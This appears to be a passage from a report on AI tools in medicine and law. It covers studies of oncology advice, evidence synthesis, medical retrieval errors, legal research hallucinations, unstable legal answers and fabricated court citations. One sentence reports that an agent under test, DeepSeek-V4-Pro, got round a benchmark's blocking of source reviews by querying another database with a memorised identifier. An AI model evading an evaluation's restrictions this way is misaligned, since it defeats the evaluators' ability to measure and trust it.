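Most published studies of the system measured how often it agreed with a tumour board, a group of specialists who decide together how to treat each patient. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects several of these results.

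| Country | Breast | Lung | Bowel | Stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 93% | 96.4% | 81.0% (colon), 92.7% (rectum) | – |
| Thailand | 76% | 91% | 89% | 78% |
| China | 79.0% | 96.9% | – | – |

Agreement could also differ widely between studies of the same cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reported 91% agreement for bowel cancer among 250 patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, while *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reported 66.9% among 175 patients. In the second study, agreement fell from 87.5% for stage I cancers to 47.1% for stage IV, although only 17 patients had stage IV cancer.

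These percentages depend on what counts as agreement. The system sorted treatments into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*). Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a match with either of the first two categories as agreement. In the study of 175 patients, the board's choice was "Recommended" for 44.0% and "For consideration" for another 22.9%, so counting only "Recommended" treatments would have cut agreement from 67% to 44%.

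High agreement means the doctors on the board can predict a system's output, but it doesn't show that the advice is right. The board and the system could share a mistake, and a system that improved on the board's decisions would have to disagree with some of them. Disagreement isn't always an error, since the main reason for it in the Chinese results above was cost. The percentages also don't measure whether patients lived longer.

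In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

Newer cancer tools cite guidelines and studies directly, but their evaluations can also leave out patient outcomes. In *Clinical Reasoning AI for Oncology Treatment Planning* (2026), specialists reviewed written cases and gave the tool OncoBrain an average of 4.6 out of 5 for matching evidence and guidelines. These ratings show that experts thought well of its plans, but the evaluation did not measure what happened to patients.

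### Whether models follow the rules of evidence

Cochrane, a non-profit organisation, publishes systematic reviews that researchers often use as a standard. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them 284 questions, such as whether closing a hole in the heart with a device prevents more strokes than drugs do (the review found no difference). Models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data".

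DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62% of its answers matching the reviews. It was right 92% of the time when every study, read alone, supported the review's answer, and 41% when none did. In those latter cases, a reader has to combine the studies or distrust them, as the reviewers had done. The models did worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence didn't remove the pattern, and versions with extra medical training did no better than the originals.

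All of these models have successors, but a test from November 2026 found a similar weakness. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave models fixed sets of abstracts, so poor answers could not be due to a poor search. In one set, rat studies disagreed on whether the hormone ANP stimulates or inhibits the release of renin, which helps control blood pressure. On real conflicts like this one, the models reached the experts' main conclusion in only 4 to 34% of cases. The leading models did much better when the studies only appeared to conflict, and when the abstracts couldn't settle the question. Some of the mismatch may be a matter of judgement, because the stronger models often chose a conclusion that had supporting evidence but that the experts had ranked lower.

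An assistant normally has to find studies as well as weigh them. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions and tested eight models and research agents with web access. A program hid the reviews and any search results published after them, so that the agents could not just repeat a review's conclusion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reached one review by querying a different database with an identifier it had memorised, and the researchers then blocked that route.

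To score an answer, a language model split it into single facts and compared them with the review:

precision = share of facts the review supports × (1 − share the review contradicts)

recall = share of the facts in the review's conclusion that the answer covers

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an answer contains ten facts, of which the review supports six and contradicts one, and covers half of the review's conclusion. Its precision is 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.52. The best agent in the test, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, averaged 0.337. A true statement that the review doesn't mention also lowers precision, so this score doesn't mean that two-thirds of what the agent wrote was false. The labels also involve judgement. Two doctors who labelled the same facts for precision agreed on 69% of them.

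A cautious reader might ask a model how strong the evidence for a claim is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence for claims, and their grades were no better than chance. A simple formula applied to the models' internal numbers could tell claims of different grades apart about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but it relied largely on wording and didn't work on new topics. The reference grades were also a weak standard. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of single trials and were graded by how each trial ranked against the others on an automatic quality score, so a doctor might have graded many of them differently.

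A retracted study should normally get no weight. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, showed three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82 to 88% of cases, the models said that the article had not been retracted. They rarely made the opposite mistake, wrongly calling 28 of 34,070 sound articles retracted. The problem is fairly simple to fix in a search-connected assistant, because a hand-written program can look up each article's status and remove retracted ones before the model reads them.

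### Scoring the search and the answer separately

The most detailed evaluation of medical RAG is *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025). It used 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam, along with a list of 1,924 facts that good answers would need. GPT-4o and a small Llama model answered each question with and without retrieved passages. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 judgements of the passages, citations and answers.

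The search was the first weak point, since only 22% of the top 16 passages it returned contained a fact that the answer needed. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. When one patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the Llama model used them in its answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
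| Relevant passages that the model cited | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Factual answers without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Factual answers with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

Retrieval also led the models to leave out needed facts. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, the Llama model included that fact 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered from stored knowledge alone. When the search found the evidence and the model cited it, retrieval raised the rate from 51.9% to 57.1%. A doctor reading the answer can't easily notice such an omission, because the rest of the text may be correct and well cited.

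Kim, Sohn and colleagues then tried two fixes. The model reasoned about the question and used that reasoning to improve its search query, and a filter trained on the experts' judgements removed irrelevant passages. With both fixes, the small Llama model's accuracy on five sets of exam-style questions was 6.6 percentage points higher than without retrieval. In 2,019 real dermatology records, its first suggestion matched a documented diagnosis 10.5 percentage points more often.

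The gain generally shrank as models got stronger. Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.6 points on the exam-style questions, and the two strongest of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, gained nothing. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on the exam-style questions and 5.0 on published clinical cases, and even with the repairs it scored about a point lower than without retrieval. Strong models probably learned most of what such tests cover during training, so the retrieved passages add little and can mislead. These results are weaker evidence about new guidelines or a hospital's own protocols, which a model can't have learned in training and which these tests rarely include.

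The new search method could also make an early mistake worse. In the case of a child with ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, the model's first guess was parvovirus. It then searched for parvovirus and never retrieved evidence for ehrlichiosis. In a separate check of 40 dermatology cases, the small model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six, whether it used ordinary retrieval, improved retrieval or no retrieval.

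### From a misread study to a treatment

One of GPT-4o's errors in this evaluation shows how a model can mislead a patient by giving a source the wrong weight. The model wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. But the study measured how the body absorbs and removes the drug, and didn't examine which dose is safest.

The documented case ends with the answer, but a doctor could read that answer while advising a 70-year-old who once had a stomach ulcer and takes 200 mg for knee pain. If the doctor concluded that 400 mg is safer and doubled the dose, the patient's risk of bleeding would rise.

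| Step | What goes wrong | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | An absorption study ranks highly for a question about safety | A filter for passages that don't address the question |
| Writing | The model treats the dose used in the study as the safest dose | A check of whether the source supports the word "safest" |
| Reading | The doctor accepts the sentence because it has a citation | Opening the study |
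| Prescribing | The doctor doubles the dose | A check of the patient's history |
| Dispensing | The patient receives the higher dose | A pharmacist who asks about ulcers |

Any of these checks could fail. Even with the filter that Kim, Sohn and colleagues built, experts judged 36% of the cited passages irrelevant in a later test. A program that only looked for the number in the source would pass the sentence, because the study does mention 400 mg. A hand-written dose limit would also pass it, since 400 mg is an ordinary dose. Opening the study would expose the mistake most directly, but the doctor may not open it because nothing about the answer looks wrong.

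### OpenEvidence and consumer search

OpenEvidence is a search-connected AI assistant that many clinicians now use in their daily work. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, OpenEvidence's monthly users in the United States rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the same research, adds that a third of the questions were about treatment and 14% were about diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35 to 88% of doctors' questions fell outside their own field. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the study didn't measure whether the answers were right.

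OpenEvidence did better than general models in the largest comparison between them. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

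| System | Score for accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources. But doctors' preferences are a weak test of how well a system uses evidence. Two-thirds of the doctors were assigned to see only the text of the answers, so they rated the quality of sources without seeing the citations. The results were similar for the doctors who did see them. The typical comparison took about two minutes. Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and the scores don't measure how often both answers were wrong.

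A study from NYU Langone Health reached the opposite result. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat OpenEvidence and another clinical tool, UpToDate Expert AI. AI models graded the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and doctors graded the answers to 100 real clinical questions. OpenEvidence objected that general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training, and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stands by the study and says they disclosed their interests as the rules required.

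The benchmark objection doesn't apply to the 100 clinical questions, which two outside experts told Spichak were the most convincing part. The comparison by Feng and colleagues has its own conflict of interest, because OpenEvidence supplied the questions, sent out the surveys and paid the doctors. The studies also tested different versions of GPT and Claude, and together they don't settle which kind of tool is better.

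Average ratings can hide individual dangerous answers. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, September 2026) described a study in which OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that did not apply. *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026), published the same day, reported that a new model from the company had correctly answered every question on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The pharmacy researchers almost certainly used an earlier model, so the new one may avoid those errors. But a perfect score on MedQA can't show that, because the exam doesn't test whether a system picks the right study for a particular patient.

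Smaller evaluations suggest that handling evidence is a weakness. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in several countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. They rated 88% of its answers as completely or almost entirely accurate, but gave lower ratings for argument and evidence (75%) and for comprehensiveness (73%). Its answers matched guidelines better for the United States than for other countries. *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product, reports that answers can vary by day and by account. When the reviewers repeated a question about cervical screening a month later, the new report contained ten new references.

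Patients mostly use consumer search engines and chatbots. Jung and colleagues tested OpenEvidence and several consumer-facing systems, including Google's AI Overview, on their Cochrane questions. The reviews were not hidden this time, so the systems could have found and repeated the right conclusion. Their F1 scores were still only 0.361 to 0.522, and some answers contradicted the review. An incomplete answer may do more harm in consumer use than in a clinic, because a patient is less likely than a clinician to know what is missing.

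### Doctors with and without AI

A good answer helps a patient only if a doctor uses it well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with or without a language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors with access to the model gained little of its advantage.

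Later trials have been somewhat more positive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are also trained to use AI. Written cases make the models look better than they are, because someone has already picked out the relevant facts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) notes that leading models now match or beat clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, but that most of the studies use written cases and don't establish safety in real care.

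*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers checked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot. They compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot before the consultation with the notes of doctors whose patients had not. A program did no better than chance at telling the two sets apart. The researchers take this as evidence against copying, but the two sets would also be hard to tell apart if the doctors had paid little attention to the chatbot.

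### Whether clinicians notice wrong answers

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest measurement of how often clinicians miss an AI's errors. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
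|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An AI that was wrong on 5% of images would make 50 errors in 1,000 images. If these rates held, an inexperienced radiologist would correct about 10 of them and a very experienced one about 23. The real figures could be quite different, because the researchers chose the errors themselves and used no AI. A short suggested category also gives a reader less to check than a written answer with sources.

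Studies show that clinicians tend to rely too heavily on automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to accept errors, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to check. Explanations didn't reliably help, and sometimes increased trust in a wrong recommendation.

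Telling doctors that advice comes from an AI may not make them more careful. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which hospital specialists in internal medicine followed recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed a human specialist or an AI had written them. Following both equally is reasonable if the advice is equally good, and doctors who overruled the AI more often would also reject more correct advice. But human consultants and language models make different mistakes. A language model might take a dose from a study of something else and present it as the safest one, which a consultant is unlikely to do.

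Many of the questions doctors ask OpenEvidence are outside their specialty, which makes errors harder to notice. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose. A dose can be checked against the drug's official label in a minute, and doing so could have caught the heart drug error that the pharmacy researchers found. For difficult cases, Rodman asks a general model for a second opinion, which can't be checked against a label.

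## Risks in law

Some of law's rules for how much a source counts are stricter than medicine's. A small trial gets a low weight in a systematic review, but several small trials can add up. A legal rule that the highest court has rejected normally has no force, however many older decisions repeat it.

In the United States and other common-law countries, court decisions are a source of law. An earlier decision, or precedent, is binding if a court has to follow it and persuasive if the court may consider it but can decide otherwise. Whether a precedent is binding depends on the hierarchy of the courts and on jurisdiction, meaning the territory and subjects over which a court has power. For example, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit binds federal trial courts in Kentucky but not those in California.

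Only a decision's holding, its ruling on a point the court had to settle, can bind later courts. A passing remark in the same opinion is at most persuasive, even if it answers a later question more clearly than the holding does. Later law can displace earlier law, as when a legislature replaces a statute or a court overrules a precedent.

These rules can make the authority of one case depend on several others. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives the example of a decision that went against a binding precedent. Such a decision normally doesn't bind later courts. But if another court had already overruled that precedent, going against it was no mistake, and the decision can still bind them.

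A passage rarely contains all this information. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) therefore argues that a legal search system should check records maintained by legal experts to find out whether a rule is still valid, rather than infer it from the text. It also warns that a fragment cut from a longer document can suggest a rule that doesn't exist or leave out the conditions on a real one.

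### A relevant passage with no authority

Suppose a lawyer asks, "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that states could not place an undue burden on abortion before a fetus is viable. The Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), so the standard no longer applies under the federal constitution. Courts now use rational basis review, which requires only that a law have a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose. A state's constitution may still give more protection.

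The table shows how a retriever might rate three passages. The similarity scores are invented.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Authority on the federal question now |
|---|---|---|
| *Casey* states the undue burden standard | 0.92 | None |
| A 2019 trial court applies that standard | 0.90 | None |
| *Dobbs* adopts rational basis review | 0.65 | Binding |

A retriever that returned only the top two passages would leave out the one that settles the question. Watson's method of adding weighted scores could make a similar mistake, because a high score for wording can offset a low score for authority. Multiplying the two scores would be closer to the legal rule. If authority is 0 for *Casey* and 1 for *Dobbs*, their weights are 0.92 × 0 = 0 and 0.65 × 1 = 0.65.

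*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which two commercial products presented overturned abortion law as current. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI stated that the undue burden standard still applied, although *Casey*, the case it relied on for that standard, had been overturned. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned, but drew on that case's discussion of *Casey*. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake and cited three articles that all discussed the reversal, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

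Lawyers can check cases with a citator, a service that flags decisions that later courts have overruled or criticised. In Lexis, *Reynolds* had a positive symbol, so checking only the linked case would not have exposed the error. Removing every flagged case before the model writes wouldn't solve the problem, because a case with a red flag in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database, is no longer good law on at least one point but may still be valid on others.

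Hiding flagged cases can also make errors harder to find. Magesh and colleagues several times saw Westlaw's AI tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out cases with a red flag. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the citations that the rule was outdated.

### The Stanford test

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested three legal research products on 202 questions they had written or collected. Most of the products' makers had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid hallucinations. Of the questions, 80 were on general legal research, 70 were on differences between jurisdictions or changes over time, 22 had a false premise, and 30 were on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

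The researchers classified an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They did not count an overruled case as support. An incomplete answer failed to address the question or gave no sources for its main claims. An accurate answer was correct and properly sourced, though it could leave part of the question unanswered.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
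|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI answered far fewer questions properly. Among complete answers, about 21% from Lexis+ AI were hallucinated, compared with about 46% from Ask Practical Law AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than all three tools.

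Retrieval mostly replaced invented cases with subtler errors, such as wrong descriptions of real cases. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, although the Supreme Court had held the opposite. The tool also presented a defendant's announcement about property in the online game Second Life as the court's ruling. A reader can find these errors by reading the cases.

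Other answers described a rule accurately but gave it the wrong weight. Lexis+ AI presented a rule about car searches from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool reported a ruling by three Ninth Circuit judges but attributed it to the larger group of judges on that court who had overruled them. To find errors like these, a reader needs to know which court made a decision and what happened to it afterward.

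The researchers found that authorities that didn't apply, such as those from the wrong jurisdiction or those a court had overruled, contributed to 38% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical Law AI and 23% from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors were the most common cause of hallucinations from Westlaw's tool, contributing to 61% of them, and often occurred even though the retrieved documents seemed relevant.

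The 202 questions were deliberately difficult, so these percentages don't show how often lawyers receive wrong answers in daily work. Grading also involved judgement, and a fourth person who rechecked 48 of the answers agreed with the original label 85% of the time.

### How the figures have moved

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the Stanford figures predate Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel Legal, released that August. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gives their range of 17 to 33% as the rate at which legal research systems with retrieval hallucinate.

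A newer test produced much better results, but for different products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and a group of lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers to about 200 questions without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for half the total score, source quality for 40%, and presentation for 10%. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

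The legal products and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy on the questions they answered. The legal products scored six points higher for their sources. ChatGPT had the advantage on questions that needed the latest information, because it could search the open web while the legal products often searched only their own databases.

These scores don't show that the error rate has halved since the Stanford test. Over a third of the Stanford questions concerned jurisdiction or changes in the law, while only 14 of Vals AI's questions involved more than one jurisdiction. Average scores were 14 points lower on those questions. Vals AI also told each participant which jurisdiction to search, which removed one of the main difficulties of legal research. Companies chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication. All the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's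 *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested systems that researchers had built from two retrievers and four language models. One retriever matched keywords and the other compared meanings with a neural network. The systems answered 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR), in English, and a national civil code, in French. The table gives the share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support.

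| Model | GDPR, keyword | GDPR, neural | Civil code, keyword | Civil code, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 36.2% | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 20.1% | 21.5% | 41.1% | 13.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.3% | 45.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5 did better with the keyword retriever on both bodies of law, and GPT-4 did better with the neural one. A designer who picked the best retriever for GPT-4 and later upgraded to GPT-5 could therefore end up with more errors, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model.

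Longer answers are also more likely to contain an unsupported claim. With keyword retrieval, GPT-5's answers about the GDPR made an average of 18 claims, and 1.5% of them lacked support. If such errors occurred independently, the chance of at least one in an answer would be 1 − 0.985^18, or 24%, close to the 20.1% in the table. A lawyer who checks a few claims in a long answer will usually find nothing wrong.

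Das and colleagues also calculated a stricter rate that counted only claims the evidence contradicted. This rate should be lower, but for GPT-5 with keyword retrieval on the civil code it was 16.6%, twice the 8.3% in the table. The two measures therefore can't be based on the same set of labels, and small differences between systems are not very reliable. In a separate set of 142 questions written by legal experts, those with a false premise produced high error rates. People without legal training may be more likely to ask such questions.

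### Recognising an overruled case

Better retrieval would not be enough if a model couldn't read an opinion and identify the earlier case it overruled. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested this ability in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. They gave five models the full text of the later decision in each pair, which explicitly overruled the earlier one, and asked which case or cases it had overruled.

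Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% right and GPT-5 got 71%, with an answer counted as wrong if it missed any of several overruled cases. GPT-5 got 82% right for decisions since 1954, but only 35% for those before 1882. When asked about a 1914 decision, a smaller Gemini model answered with *Miles v. Graham*, a case that the opinion never mentioned and that the Court didn't decide until 1925.

When the researchers named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" for 55 of the 236 pairs. When they asked instead whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, it was right every time. But the correct answer to that question was always "false", so GPT-5 may only have compared the dates.

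All five models have successors, and a search system doesn't have to use a language model for this task. The researchers took their pairs from a public list of overruled Supreme Court decisions, which a simple program could also search. Such a list wouldn't catch an outdated rule in a case that is still valid, as in the *Reynolds* example.

### Asking the same legal question twice

Courts are supposed to treat similar cases alike, so a system that gives two clients opposite answers to the same question is a particular problem in law. In 2007, Virginia's Supreme Court removed from office a judge who had settled a child custody matter by tossing a coin. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) uses this case to introduce an experiment on how much language models' legal conclusions depend on chance.

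Researchers took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. A language model summarised the facts and each side's best arguments, changed the names and avoided hints about the outcome. For each case, the researchers asked three models 20 times each which side should win, with the temperature set to 0. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed from the others.

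| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

On many questions, only one or two of Gemini's 20 answers differed, so these percentages don't mean that half of its answers changed from one run to the next. In the researchers' example of an evenly matched question, a model favours one side 14 times and the other 6 times. Two lawyers who each asked it once would have a 42% chance (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) of getting opposite answers.

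A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how much weight they gave to the competing arguments. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was broader than necessary, and each model's answer to that question changed between runs.

*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that if a question allows several legal approaches, differing answers may all be defensible. A lawyer would then want to see the competing arguments, which a single confident answer would hide. That defence applies to close cases like these 500, but not to the undue burden question, to which federal law gives one answer.

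The unstable questions also vary by model. Only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, so a lawyer can't use one model's instability to predict another's. All three models are now old, and none searched for information, because each question already contained the facts and arguments.

Legal databases returned very different search results even before language models. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart entered the same searches into six legal databases, including Westlaw and Lexis, and compared the top ten cases from each. On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's results, and about 7% appeared in all six. Two lawyers whose firms subscribed to different services could therefore start from very different cases. They would still read and weigh those cases themselves, whereas a tool with a language model does the weighing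 for them.

### False citations in court

*Mata v. Avianca* is the best-known early case of invented citations. A man sued an airline over an injury, and his lawyers researched their reply to the airline's motion to dismiss with ChatGPT, which could not search the web for them at the time. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court asked for the opinions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written.

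In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others questioned them. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

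Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of legal cases involving material made up by AI systems. The count had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that a case normally qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on such material, which can be an invented case, a false quotation or a false description of a real case. An opponent's accusation isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions where a decision discusses suspected AI use.

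Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. In an earlier count, the United States accounted for 1,116 of the 1,600 cases, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), but Charlotin says that US court records are also easier to search. A separate British tracker, which Lee (2026) describes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

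The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. When Robert's article appeared, a little over halfway through the fourth quarter, Charlotin had recorded 117 cases for that quarter. At that rate the quarter's total would be about 200, although he may add more cases later. Even so, the 1,390 cases from 2026 outnumber those from all earlier years combined.

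Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and considers the total small. His database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. It also includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. An invented case is easy to detect because a search won't find it, but a real case described wrongly can pass a basic citation check. Filings may therefore have improved less than the decline suggests.

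The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit has noticed this change in the type of error, writing in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Lawyers misrepresented real cases long before AI, as NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* points out, so a misdescribed case is weaker evidence of AI use than an invented one.

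*United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit decision, shows how such errors can come from a specialist legal product. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, was appealing the longer sentence his client received for leading others in drug trafficking. A member of his staff uploaded court documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and Howe then worked on the draft for six hours.

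The brief cited real cases but included three false quotations. It also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld the increase. In another case, the brief claimed there was no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although he had admitted doing so. Howe accepted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had failed to check them.

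The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The opinion shows that access to a legal database doesn't ensure that a draft describes its cases correctly. It doesn't establish whether CoCounsel retrieved the two cases and misread them or wrote about them from stored knowledge.

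In many other cases, the public accounts don't identify the tool, so it's unclear whether it searched for anything. One example is *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute described by Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. After the other side reported made-up quotations, a lawyer filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes another case, in which a federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs for false citations in three filings.

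Judges have made similar mistakes. TechNewsWorld quotes an interviewee who said that two federal judges' AI-assisted opinions were withdrawn after being challenged over false citations. In letters released in October 2025, Judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi described two such incidents. An intern in Neals's office used ChatGPT, and a law clerk in Wingate's used Perplexity, which searches the web. Both rulings were issued without the usual checks. An error in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief, because the parties have to obey the ruling and other lawyers may cite it as authority.

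Models invent less when they are given the relevant law. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that every model had a lower error rate when the prompt included the text of relevant laws. It also found that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were invented or contradicted the source, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. A program can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but someone has to read the case and trace its later history to check what it held and whether it still applies.

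## Relying on answers nobody foresaw, and who is liable for them

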